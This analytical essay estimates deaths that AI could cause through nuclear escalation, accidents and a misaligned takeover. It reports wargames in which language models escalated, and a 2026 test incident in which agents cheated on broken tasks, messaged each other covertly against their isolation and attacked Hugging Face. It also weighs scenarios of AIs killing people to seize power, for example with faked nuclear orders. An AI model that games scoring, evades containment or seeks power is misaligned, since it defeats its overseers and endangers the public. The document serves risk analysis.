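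Earlier experiments also found that models tend to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran five models through simulated 14-day crises with 27 possible actions, and all of them were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the tendency may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier wargame and substantially reduced escalation.

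### From a game to a real command system

None of these experiments estimates the chance that AI causes a war. For bad advice to cause one, leaders or their staff have to consult a model during a serious crisis, the model has to recommend something more aggressive than what they would otherwise have done, and they have to follow the recommendation. The experiments examine what models recommend. They don't measure how often officers would follow the advice, which Jensen and colleagues list among the questions for future research.

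Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some kind of pledge that a person will decide on any nuclear strike. If they keep those pledges, a model can't launch a strike by itself, which rules out the simplest way for AI to start a nuclear war. But a leader could still act on a model's bad summary, its exaggerated warning or its incomplete list of options.

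The war in Iran suggests that human control can become weak in practice. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the people who review AI-generated targets have very little time to check them. A decision about nuclear weapons would get far more attention than one target among thousands, but a president who thinks missiles are incoming might have only minutes to decide. Payne's accident rule is also relevant, because an opponent who sees a missile launch or an advancing army can't tell whether somebody ordered it or a machine failed. If both sides automate their responses, an error could trigger a response before anyone works out what happened.

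The simulations are therefore a reason to test the systems that armies use, with their own instructions and data, and to ask each question more than once. They are much weaker evidence about how likely war is.

### Shifts in power

AI could also make war more likely by changing how strong states expect their rivals to become. Suppose a state expects AI to make its rival far stronger within a few years. The rival might promise not to exploit that strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise, so the first state might prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a preventive war. AI could make the problem worse because its progress is fast and hard to observe from outside. Satellites can't measure the quality of a rival's software the way they can count its missile silos.

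The danger would be greatest if AI threatened a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines. Even a state that didn't want to strike first might then keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or let lower-ranking officers fire them. Either step would make an accidental war more likely.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that a shift in power would lead to a preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it decided against striking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964. An attacker would need to find all of a rival's submarines, because a single one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The defender can also use AI to hide its forces better or build decoys. A clear advantage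 sometimes prevents wars, because the weaker side gives way.

In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance of power shifted. But the instructions already contained part of that argument, because they told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The games therefore can't settle whether the models would have reasoned this way without that prompt.

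The critics seem to be right that a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI progress is unlikely. More cautious responses, such as making missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, are a bigger worry. This step is easy and looks defensive, and leaders can take it merely because they fear their submarines might be vulnerable.

A shift in power could also make a war deadlier once it starts. Factories that can mass-produce autonomous weapons might keep a war going after one side would otherwise have run out of soldiers.

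### Could AI make war less likely?

Some of the closest calls of the Cold War were false alarms. In 1979, a training scenario showing a large Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. AI that compared satellite, radar and other data might catch such errors within seconds. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so faster analysis could give leaders more time to think.

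AI could also improve the information leaders have before a crisis begins. After the Minab strike, the US military tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A tool that flags outdated records could prevent a similar strike. Such checks might also stop a government from mistaking a military exercise for preparations to attack.

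Nobody can train an AI warning system on real nuclear attacks between major powers, because there haven't been any. It would have to learn from simulations, and it might fail in a situation they didn't cover or if an enemy fed it false data. Officers may also find it harder to overrule a system that is nearly always right. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a false satellite warning of an American missile attack partly because he knew the system was new and imperfect.

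The sensors and software that help a state spot an attack early can also help it find its rival's mobile missiles, which gives the rival a reason to strike first. Armies also may not use the time they save to think. In Iran, according to Feldstein, they mainly used AI to strike as many targets as possible, and leaders confused speed with success. Better warning would reduce the risk most if governments also agreed with each other, or at least chose individually, to take longer to decide.

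### The arithmetic of nuclear war

For a war that AI makes more likely but not deadlier, the calculation of additional deaths is short:

A = p × r × d

Here p is the annual probability of the war without AI, r is the proportional increase in that probability due to AI, and d is the number of people the war would kill. An r of 0.1 means AI has made the war 10% more likely.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear war would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.05% a year if spread evenly over 78 years. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert on nuclear weapons gave a chance of about 5%, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The table uses the lowest death toll that would count for each question and assumes a world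 population of 8 billion.

| Forecast | Annual chance | Lowest toll | Expected deaths a year | Added if r is 1% | Added if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 800 million | 420,000 | 4,200 | 42,000 |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | 0.24% | 10 million | 24,000 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | 10 million | 4,800 | 48 | 480 |

On the 2022 forecast, if AI made nuclear war only about 7% more likely, it would add an average of 28,000 deaths a year, the top of the more plausible range for biological weapons. An increase of 0.04% would match the illustrative total of 170 deaths for cyberattacks. Even a 10% increase would mean only one extra war of this size in about 19,000 years, too small a change to detect in the historical record.

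The 2024 rows are lower mainly because they use the smallest toll that would count, 10 million deaths, and many nuclear wars would kill far more. If the average were 100 million, every figure in those rows would be ten times higher, and a 10% increase would add 24,000 deaths a year on the experts' forecast. The worst estimates are much higher because they include famine, which could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. In 2022, climate scientists led by Lili Xia estimated that such a famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other researchers expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, and therefore far fewer deaths from hunger.

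If AI also made the war 10% deadlier, the added deaths based on the 2022 forecast would rise from 42,000 to about 88,000 a year, slightly more than the highest figure for biological weapons, 84,000.

The forecasts are an imperfect baseline because some forecasters may already have allowed for AI. There also appears to be no published forecast of r. Christiano's 9% probability of most people dying from war or other non-takeover causes implies a very large r. If a tenth of that 9% came from nuclear wars caused by AI, the added risk would be about 0.09% a year over ten years, which is more than the entire annual risk estimated by the superforecasters. However, Christiano was imagining a period of extremely rapid change rather than armies as they are in 2026.

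An increase of 1–10% seems plausible over the next few years. Armies are adopting AI quickly, and the simulations give some reason to distrust its advice, but humans still control the weapons and have strong reasons not to use them. On the 2022 forecast, that increase would mean roughly 4,000 to 42,000 extra deaths a year, somewhat more than the range for biological weapons. On the 2024 forecasts with an average toll of 100 million, it would mean about 500 to 24,000 extra deaths a year.

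Better warning systems could offset some or all of this added risk. If faster decisions and new threats to submarines made nuclear war 15% more likely, while better warning made it 10% less likely, the net increase would be about 5%. On the 2022 forecast, that net increase would add about 21,000 deaths a year, compared with about 63,000 without the better warning. An agreement that slowed launch decisions but kept the better warning systems could prevent many of those 63,000 deaths.

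## How many people do AI accidents kill, and how large could one accident be?

AI accidents already kill people, whereas the epidemics and nuclear wars that AI might cause haven't happened. Nobody knows exactly how many people these accidents kill. According to the Milwaukee Independent, no international body records or investigates AI-related deaths. The best-known substitute, the AI Incident Database, collects public allegations of harm without ruling on each one. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database relies on news reports, so it probably misses many incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that also starts from news stories, which language models then classify. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these databases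 lack the investigators that aviation has. Adding up their entries would mix proven failures with unproven allegations, so it makes more sense to look at each kind of accident separately.

### Driver assistance

AI accident deaths are best recorded for cars. Since 2021, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report serious crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Most of the known deaths involve driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human is supposed to supervise. Basenor's *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs* cites a June 2026 count of 57 deaths in the federal data. Press and official reports, which go back further, had linked 65 deaths to Tesla's Autopilot by October 2025.

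These counts probably miss some deaths. Tesla files about 85% of the driver-assistance reports and has blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026). Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matched times and places to connect nine fatal crashes to local news stories that never mentioned driver assistance. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) says a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

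The counts also include deaths that the software may not have caused. In Clute, Texas, a Tesla with driver assistance on left the road at 104 mph, and police suspected that the driver had had a medical emergency. In June 2026, another Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas. The headline of *A Tesla on autopilot just killed a woman* (Condon, 2026) blamed the car's software, but *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by federal investigators, says the driver had manually overridden the system before the crash. It is too early to know what caused a pedestrian's death on a California highway in October, reported in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). The case against the software is stronger when investigators can point to a specific weakness. NHTSA is examining nine Tesla crashes, one of them fatal, to determine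 whether the system copes with poor visibility.

No one outside Tesla can tell whether its driver assistance kills more people than it saves, because the company doesn't publish mileage that others can check. Its reported crashes were 73% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its customers were also using the system more.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi operator, calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This net figure covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58.

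That is Waymo's own analysis, and some of its choices could make the result look better than it is. If Waymo can't get the police report for a crash in time, it leaves the crash out of the serious category. The human benchmark also includes many older cars, and Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that new cars are much safer than the average one on the road. Waymo's data also come only from city roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). But even if Waymo had missed three serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

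The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers have roughly one every 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of seeing none in m miles would be:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−m / 100 million)

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, which is Koopman's estimate of the distance needed to show that driverless cars are at least as safe as humans on this measure. Waymo has not quite driven that far, and its record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco killed someone when it hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Allowing for one fatal crash raises the required distance to about 470 million miles.

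Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that Waymo's results resemble a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replies that Waymo's cars must drive much farther before the trend can be trusted. Slotkin seems right about injuries, but the caution still makes sense for deaths, because human drivers would have killed only about three people over Waymo's total distance at the national average rate. Waymo therefore can't have saved many more lives than that so far.

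A driverless car involved in a fatal crash may not have been at fault. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, reviewed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of those where the system was on. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. Other companies' cars may be less safe. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own measure, human drivers are four times safer than its robotaxis, although that figure is based on a small number of crashes.

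A safer system can still kill a lot of people if it becomes common. Suppose driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical year, so human drivers would have had about 4,000 deaths on those miles. The driverless cars would have a gross toll of about 800 deaths a year and a net toll of minus 3,200, so banning them would raise annual road deaths by 3,200.

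### Chatbots

By late 2026, lawsuits, police statements and press reports had linked chatbots to roughly 40 deaths. About half were killings by people who had used a chatbot beforehand, sometimes to ask about weapons. These killings count as misuse if the killer used the chatbot to prepare. Most of the other deaths were suicides, but a few people died in other ways, including a woman who had a fatal seizure after ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine.

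The suicides fit best under accidents, because the usual allegation is that a product meant to help people encouraged someone's suicidal thoughts or failed to step in. In at least one case, OpenAI has blamed misuse instead. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI has called his use of ChatGPT "misuse", and says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. Both accounts could be accurate, and neither shows whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

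Most of the other links are also allegations. An inquest can provide firmer evidence. In 2022, a British coroner found that harmful online material had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Algorithms had recommended some of it to her, but the case concerned social media rather than chatbots.

The list of cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so if users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, many after talking to it. Raising or lowering that rate by 1% would add or prevent about 720 deaths a year, far more than the number of known cases. Nobody appears to have measured ChatGPT's effect on the suicide rate.

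### Medicine and industry

Deaths from industrial robots have a clear cause but little to do with AI. A search of US workplace records found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, mostly involving stationary robots. In medicine, the US regulator received reports of 144 deaths in robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. But surgeons were controlling those robots, and a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the death.

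Newer medical AI could kill people in ways that are harder to notice. If the software misses a cancer on a scan and the doctor trusts it, the patient's death will look like any other cancer death. Medical AI may well still prevent more deaths than it causes. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening, although that result doesn't show how many lives were saved.

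The car and chatbot cases together come to perhaps 20 documented deaths a year from AI accidents. The true figure could be much higher, mainly because nobody measures how many deaths AI causes in medicine and mental health.

### How could one accident kill thousands?

A car crash rarely kills more than a few people. One way for an AI accident to kill thousands is to expose a great many people to a small risk until somebody notices:

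Deaths = people exposed × added daily risk of death × days until it stops

If 100 million people used a medical chatbot, and a flaw in its advice gave each of them an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying each day, the flaw would kill about 100 people a day. If the company found the flaw within a day, about 100 people would die, but if it took two years, about 73,000 would. Finding it could be hard, because about 2,000 people in a group that size die every day from other causes.

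Something similar happened with the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004. By one estimate, it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Heart attacks are so common that doctors couldn't see the pattern in their own patients.

Accidents with visible victims tend to end sooner. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would have a fatal crash about every five days at the human rate. If a bad update made the cars 100 times as dangerous, they would have about 20 fatal crashes a day, and the company would probably stop the fleet within a day or two. The cars would have to become 5,000 times as dangerous to kill 1,000 people in a day.

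A shared flaw can also make many systems fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.1% annual chance of a software failure that kills ten patients. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a year has one and ten patients die. If all the hospitals run the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, 10,000 patients die, but only once in a thousand years on average. Expected deaths are ten a year in both cases. In practice the shared failure would probably be worse because no hospital could send its patients to another, although one fix would repair them all.

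Sharing an AI model is more dangerous when safeguards that should be independent all rely on it. Suppose a chemical plant has a controller, an alarm and a backup shutdown system, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If the same model runs all three and the same input makes it fail in each role, the chance could be close to 1%. Expected deaths would rise up to 10,000-fold, even though each system is as reliable as before.

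Past disasters give some idea of how bad a failure in a physical system or a widely used product can get.

| Disaster | Approximate deaths | What limited the toll |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation machines, 1985–87 | At least 3 | Only a few machines, each treating one patient at a time |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Regulators grounded the planes after the second crash |
| Chernobyl reactor, 1986 | 30 within months, perhaps 4,000 later | Evacuation, and distance from the reactor |
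| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Several thousand within days, perhaps over 15,000 in all | The gas dispersed |
| Banqiao and nearby dams, 1975 | 26,000 to 240,000 | The flood reached only land downstream |
| Vioxx, 1999–2004 | 40,000 to 60,000 | A trial exposed the risk and the manufacturer withdrew the drug |

The 737 MAX is probably the closest comparison for AI. Every plane carried the same flawed flight-control software, which could push the nose down because of one bad sensor. Regulators acted only after two crashes less than five months apart. The worst disasters required large amounts of poison or water near many people, and at Bhopal several safety systems were also out of order. Few operators today would give an AI control over such hazards without separate safeguards, but they might become less careful if it performed well for years.

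A software failure can be widespread without killing many people. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals and emergency call centers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but repairs took days. No one appears to have confirmed a death. Staff could often switch to paper or other equipment, but this may be harder once AI has replaced the people who know how to do the work.

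If AI adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 50,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Both probabilities are invented. Adding the documented cases brings the total to about 120, close to the 170 in the illustrative estimate for cyberattacks and far below the 2,500 at the low end for biological weapons. To reach 2,500, AI would have to add about a 5% annual chance of a disaster on the scale of Vioxx. A laboratory leak that starts a pandemic or a false alarm that starts a nuclear war could kill far more people, but the biological and war estimates already include those accidents.

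### The Hugging Face break-in

Some harm comes from AI that isn't trying to take power but pursues a goal its developers didn't want. The largest known case began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

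The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Cotra told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they kept coordinating after they had the answers, and this mistaken belief helps explain why. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One (2026).

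No published account appears to report any death or injury, but the incident had most of the conditions for a large accident. OpenAI was running many copies of the same models, and hundreds of them acted on the same false belief. The response was also slow. Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. However, the agents did not control anything that could directly kill people. A similar group could break into a hospital's systems to improve its score without wanting to hurt anybody.

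If it did, the deaths would count as accidents, because no human intended them and the agents weren't seeking power. (Deaths from a failed attempt to seize power would be counted separately.) Someone who sorts deaths by whether the AI was misaligned would count them under takeover instead. The choice doesn't affect the current toll, which is zero. Even if misaligned agents caused half of the 100 expected deaths from large accidents, moving those 50 deaths to takeover would lower the total for misuse, war and accidents by less than 2%, using a low estimate of about 3,300 a year.

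The choice would matter much more if misaligned agents could start an epidemic. If agents running a laboratory had a 0.1% annual chance of accidentally releasing a virus that kills 2.5 million people, that would add 2,500 expected deaths a year. Counting those deaths as accidents would raise the accident share of that low total from about 4% to 45%. Counting them with takeover would leave the accident share at 4% and make misaligned AI look much deadlier, even if it never takes power.

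## How lethal must a takeover be to outweigh the other causes?

The more plausible estimates for misuse, war and accidents add up to about 3,300 to 70,000 additional deaths a year. A 1% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity would mean 40 million expected deaths, and the other causes would take more than 500 years to kill that many people at the higher rate. Takeover would therefore account for most expected deaths unless it is very unlikely, it would leave nearly everyone alive, or the estimates for the other causes are far too low.

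### Where an estimate of 50% comes from

In Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he breaks the estimate into parts, so readers can replace any they disagree with.

Most of the deaths come from industrial expansion. AIs with effectively all power might build so much industry that Earth becomes uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive in shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. AIs with even a very slight motive to keep humans alive might therefore do it.

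Greenblatt puts an 85% chance on AIs having at least that slight motive. Even if they do, he allows about a 15% chance that it isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are racing one another, are too impatient to wait a month, or never get around to it. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which leaves a 28% chance that it is missing or too weak. Some AIs might also have no interest in expanding quickly, so he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction.

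AIs might also kill people to take or keep power. They might want to kill people, or alter them beyond recognition, because training left them with strange preferences about humans. The table shows what each cause contributes.

| Cause | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| Taking and keeping power | 25%, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5% |
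| Wanting to kill or alter people | Not stated (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |
| Combined | About 50% | About 25% |

The first two averages already add up to more than 50%, but adding them counts some deaths twice. If the causes are independent, 70% of people survive the expansion, 75% survive the struggle for power and perhaps 94% survive the AIs' other preferences. Multiplying these gives 49% who survive all three, so about half die, which matches Greenblatt's total.

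Greenblatt counts more things as death than a government would, including drastically changing someone's personality without informed consent, and copying a person's mind into a computer if that person would object even after thinking it over. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, he says that counting or excluding these copies makes little difference to his numbers. He also raises his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35%. If this adds ten percentage points to the average deaths from expansion, the same multiplication gives a takeover lethality of about 58%.

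### Would AIs spare humans if it cost almost nothing?

Greenblatt bases his 85% on two reasons AIs might keep humans alive. The first is that they might care slightly about humans because of how humans trained them. In the comments, he put this at about 35%, taking "slightly" to mean that they would spend at least one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. The second is that they might do so as part of a trade. They might one day meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humans alive, or they might engage in *acausal trade*, in which beings that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that trade would be reason enough, provided the AIs care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

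Many readers will be reluctant to base a death toll on that. Without trade, the chance that AIs have a sufficient motive to keep humans alive drops from 72% to about 30%, and Greenblatt's other numbers then imply that a takeover kills roughly 80% of people. One critic of the notes gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to keep humans alive, whether from kindness or trade. On that view, a takeover kills over 90% of people.

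Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is overwhelmingly likely that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is that the AI uses up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says an AI indifferent to humans could burn the biosphere for energy, or collect so much sunlight that the Earth froze. He adds that it would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they had just built one superintelligent AI and might build a rival.

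Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AIs wouldn't leave Earth alone just because the solar system is huge and doing so would be easy, as the usual reply assumes. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can afford to give the money, but he won't unless he wants to.

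Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a motive to spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. But because it would take so few, even a tiny motive could be enough, so the disagreement is over how likely a tiny motive is. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as solving alignment, and that an AI that did care might replace us with something it liked better. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano replied that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on goals they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

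Another commenter objected that a slight preference doesn't usually get even a small share of the budget. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will just buy peaches. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, the kind that stops most people from killing a weaker group to get slightly richer, even if they rarely think about that group. People clearly can care in this way, but that is weak evidence that AIs would, because humans evolved among others they had to cooperate with, and nobody can yet test what training does to the values of a superintelligent AI.

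### Deaths in the struggle for power

A slight wish to keep humans alive won't protect them if killing them helps an AI win. Christiano thinks conflict is more likely than indifference to cause mass death. AIs at war with one another might seize resources that humans need, because a few days' lead could decide the war. A fairly weak AI might also have to kill humans to make itself safe from them.

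Greenblatt's 25% estimate for this stage is lower than some critics expect, partly because coups tend to kill only a small fraction of a country's people. An AI that can gain influence quietly may also have little reason to use violence, which could provoke a stronger response. Critics replied that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI with enough robots might need neither. One suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war with faked orders and then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

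A team at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, found that killing everyone would be very hard. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease with a 99.99% death rate would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks an AI could probably cause extinction only with several engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases, and only if it could keep operating without human help. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control would have time to kill the survivors later. Although this debate matters a great deal for the risk of extinction, it hardly changes the number of expected deaths, because a takeover that leaves 800,000 survivors kills almost as many people as one that leaves none.

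The same caution applies to optimism about humanity's survival. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that if humanity lost power to AI, it would have perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving past 2100. He argues that a tiny fraction of AIs caring a tiny amount about humans would be enough, and that killing everyone would be a waste of effort. He also expects most people to feel fine about many of the ways AIs could gain power, which is a better reason to expect few deaths than humanity's survival is.

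In April 2024, Matthew Barnett gave another reason to expect little violence. He argued in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments, so misaligned AIs would instead seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with humans. If he is right, a misaligned takeover is less likely, because AIs that gain power through deals they largely keep don't count as taking over. His argument is much less relevant to how many people would die if AIs did seize power by force.

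### All or nothing

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, Levin thinks superintelligent AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, as estimates like 50% can suggest. If AIs began boiling the oceans, humans would fight back. Either they would win early or the AIs would exterminate them to end the threat. Societies also tend to hold up until their defenses fail and then collapse quickly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the death rate jumps.

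Levin compares this to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Crashes that kill 35% or 50% of the passengers are rare, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces them.

Levin puts a 29% chance on superintelligent AI killing everyone or leaving only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% on it killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. Levin says this implies about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. The figure seems to come from adding half of the 8% to the 29% and dividing by the 37% chance that more than 1% of people die:

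(29% + 4%) ÷ (29% + 8%) ≈ 89%

This assumes that none of the 63% involves a takeover. If 20 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, lethality would be 33% ÷ 57%, or about 58%. Levin and Greenblatt could then agree on expected deaths but disagree greatly about what a takeover would be like.

### Break-even lethality

If P is the probability of a takeover, L its lethality and N the world population, expected takeover deaths are P × L × N. Setting this equal to D, the expected deaths from all other causes, gives the *break-even lethality*:

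L* = D ÷ (P × N)

A takeover accounts for more than half of expected deaths from AI if it would kill a larger fraction of people than L*. The estimates of deaths from takeover and from the other causes have to cover the same period.

In 2023, for example, Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of takeover, an 11% chance that most people die because of one, and a 9% chance that most people die from other causes. Suppose, for simplicity, that "most people die" means everyone dies in both cases. Break-even lethality is then 9 ÷ 22, or 41%. The next table shows expected deaths as a percentage of humanity.

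| Takeover lethality | Takeover deaths | Other deaths | Total | Share from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19.8 | 9 | 28.8 | 31% |
| 50% | 11 | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 9 | 11.2 | 80% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 | 98% |

If the assumed lethality of a takeover falls from 50% to 10%, the share of expected deaths from other causes rises from 45% to about 80%, but only because takeover deaths fall. In a world of 8 billion people, other causes kill 720 million in expectation either way, while the total falls from 1.6 billion to about 900 million. Someone who thinks most people would survive a takeover should conclude that other causes make up more of the problem and that the problem is smaller.

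The 41% holds only if takeovers that kill most people kill the same share of the population, on average, as other catastrophes that do. If those takeovers kill everyone while wars and pandemics kill 60% on average, the 9 becomes 5.4 and break-even lethality falls to about 25%. Christiano said he had implicitly treated the chance of most people dying from other causes as close to the chance of extinction from them, but wasn't sure that was right.

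### When the other risks are small

Break-even lethality is far lower for someone who expects only the dangers that forecasters have estimated so far. Suppose AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a large epidemic, the increase implied by the 2025 survey if models could match top virologists. Over ten years, that is 0.12 extra epidemics on average. If each one kills a million people, AI adds 120,000 expected deaths. A 5% chance of takeover over the same ten years puts 400 million lives at risk in expectation, so:

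L* = 120,000 ÷ 400 million = 0.03%

If each epidemic kills 100 million people, L* rises to 3%. The table below adds the estimates for all causes combined, as well as a lower chance of takeover.

| Source of other deaths over ten years | Expected deaths | L* if takeover is 5% likely | L* if takeover is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics that kill 1 million | 120,000 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Epidemics that kill 100 million | 12 million | 3% | 15% |
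| All causes, 3,300 deaths a year | 33,000 | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| All causes, 70,000 deaths a year | 700,000 | 0.18% | 0.9% |

In the last row, where the chance of takeover is 5%, a takeover would have to kill only about 14 million people for its expected deaths to match those from all the other causes combined. That is close to the number of excess deaths in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

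Christiano's break-even figure of 41% is almost 1,400 times the 0.03% in the first row. He expects 720 million deaths from other causes, 6,000 times the first row's 120,000, but he also considers takeover 4.4 times as likely, which lowers his break-even figure. He was imagining the decade after AI makes human labor obsolete, when new weapons might appear faster than anyone could defend against them. The epidemic forecasts are about 2028 and AI that helps people do existing kinds of biology, so he and the forecasters could both be right.

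The choice between these cases depends mainly on whether AI will lead to disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people while humans are still in charge. A few such disasters would kill more people than all the smaller ones combined. If there were also a 1% chance of an AI-enabled war or pandemic killing a billion people during the ten years, expected deaths would rise by 10 million and, assuming a 5% chance of takeover, L* would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

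### Failed attempts

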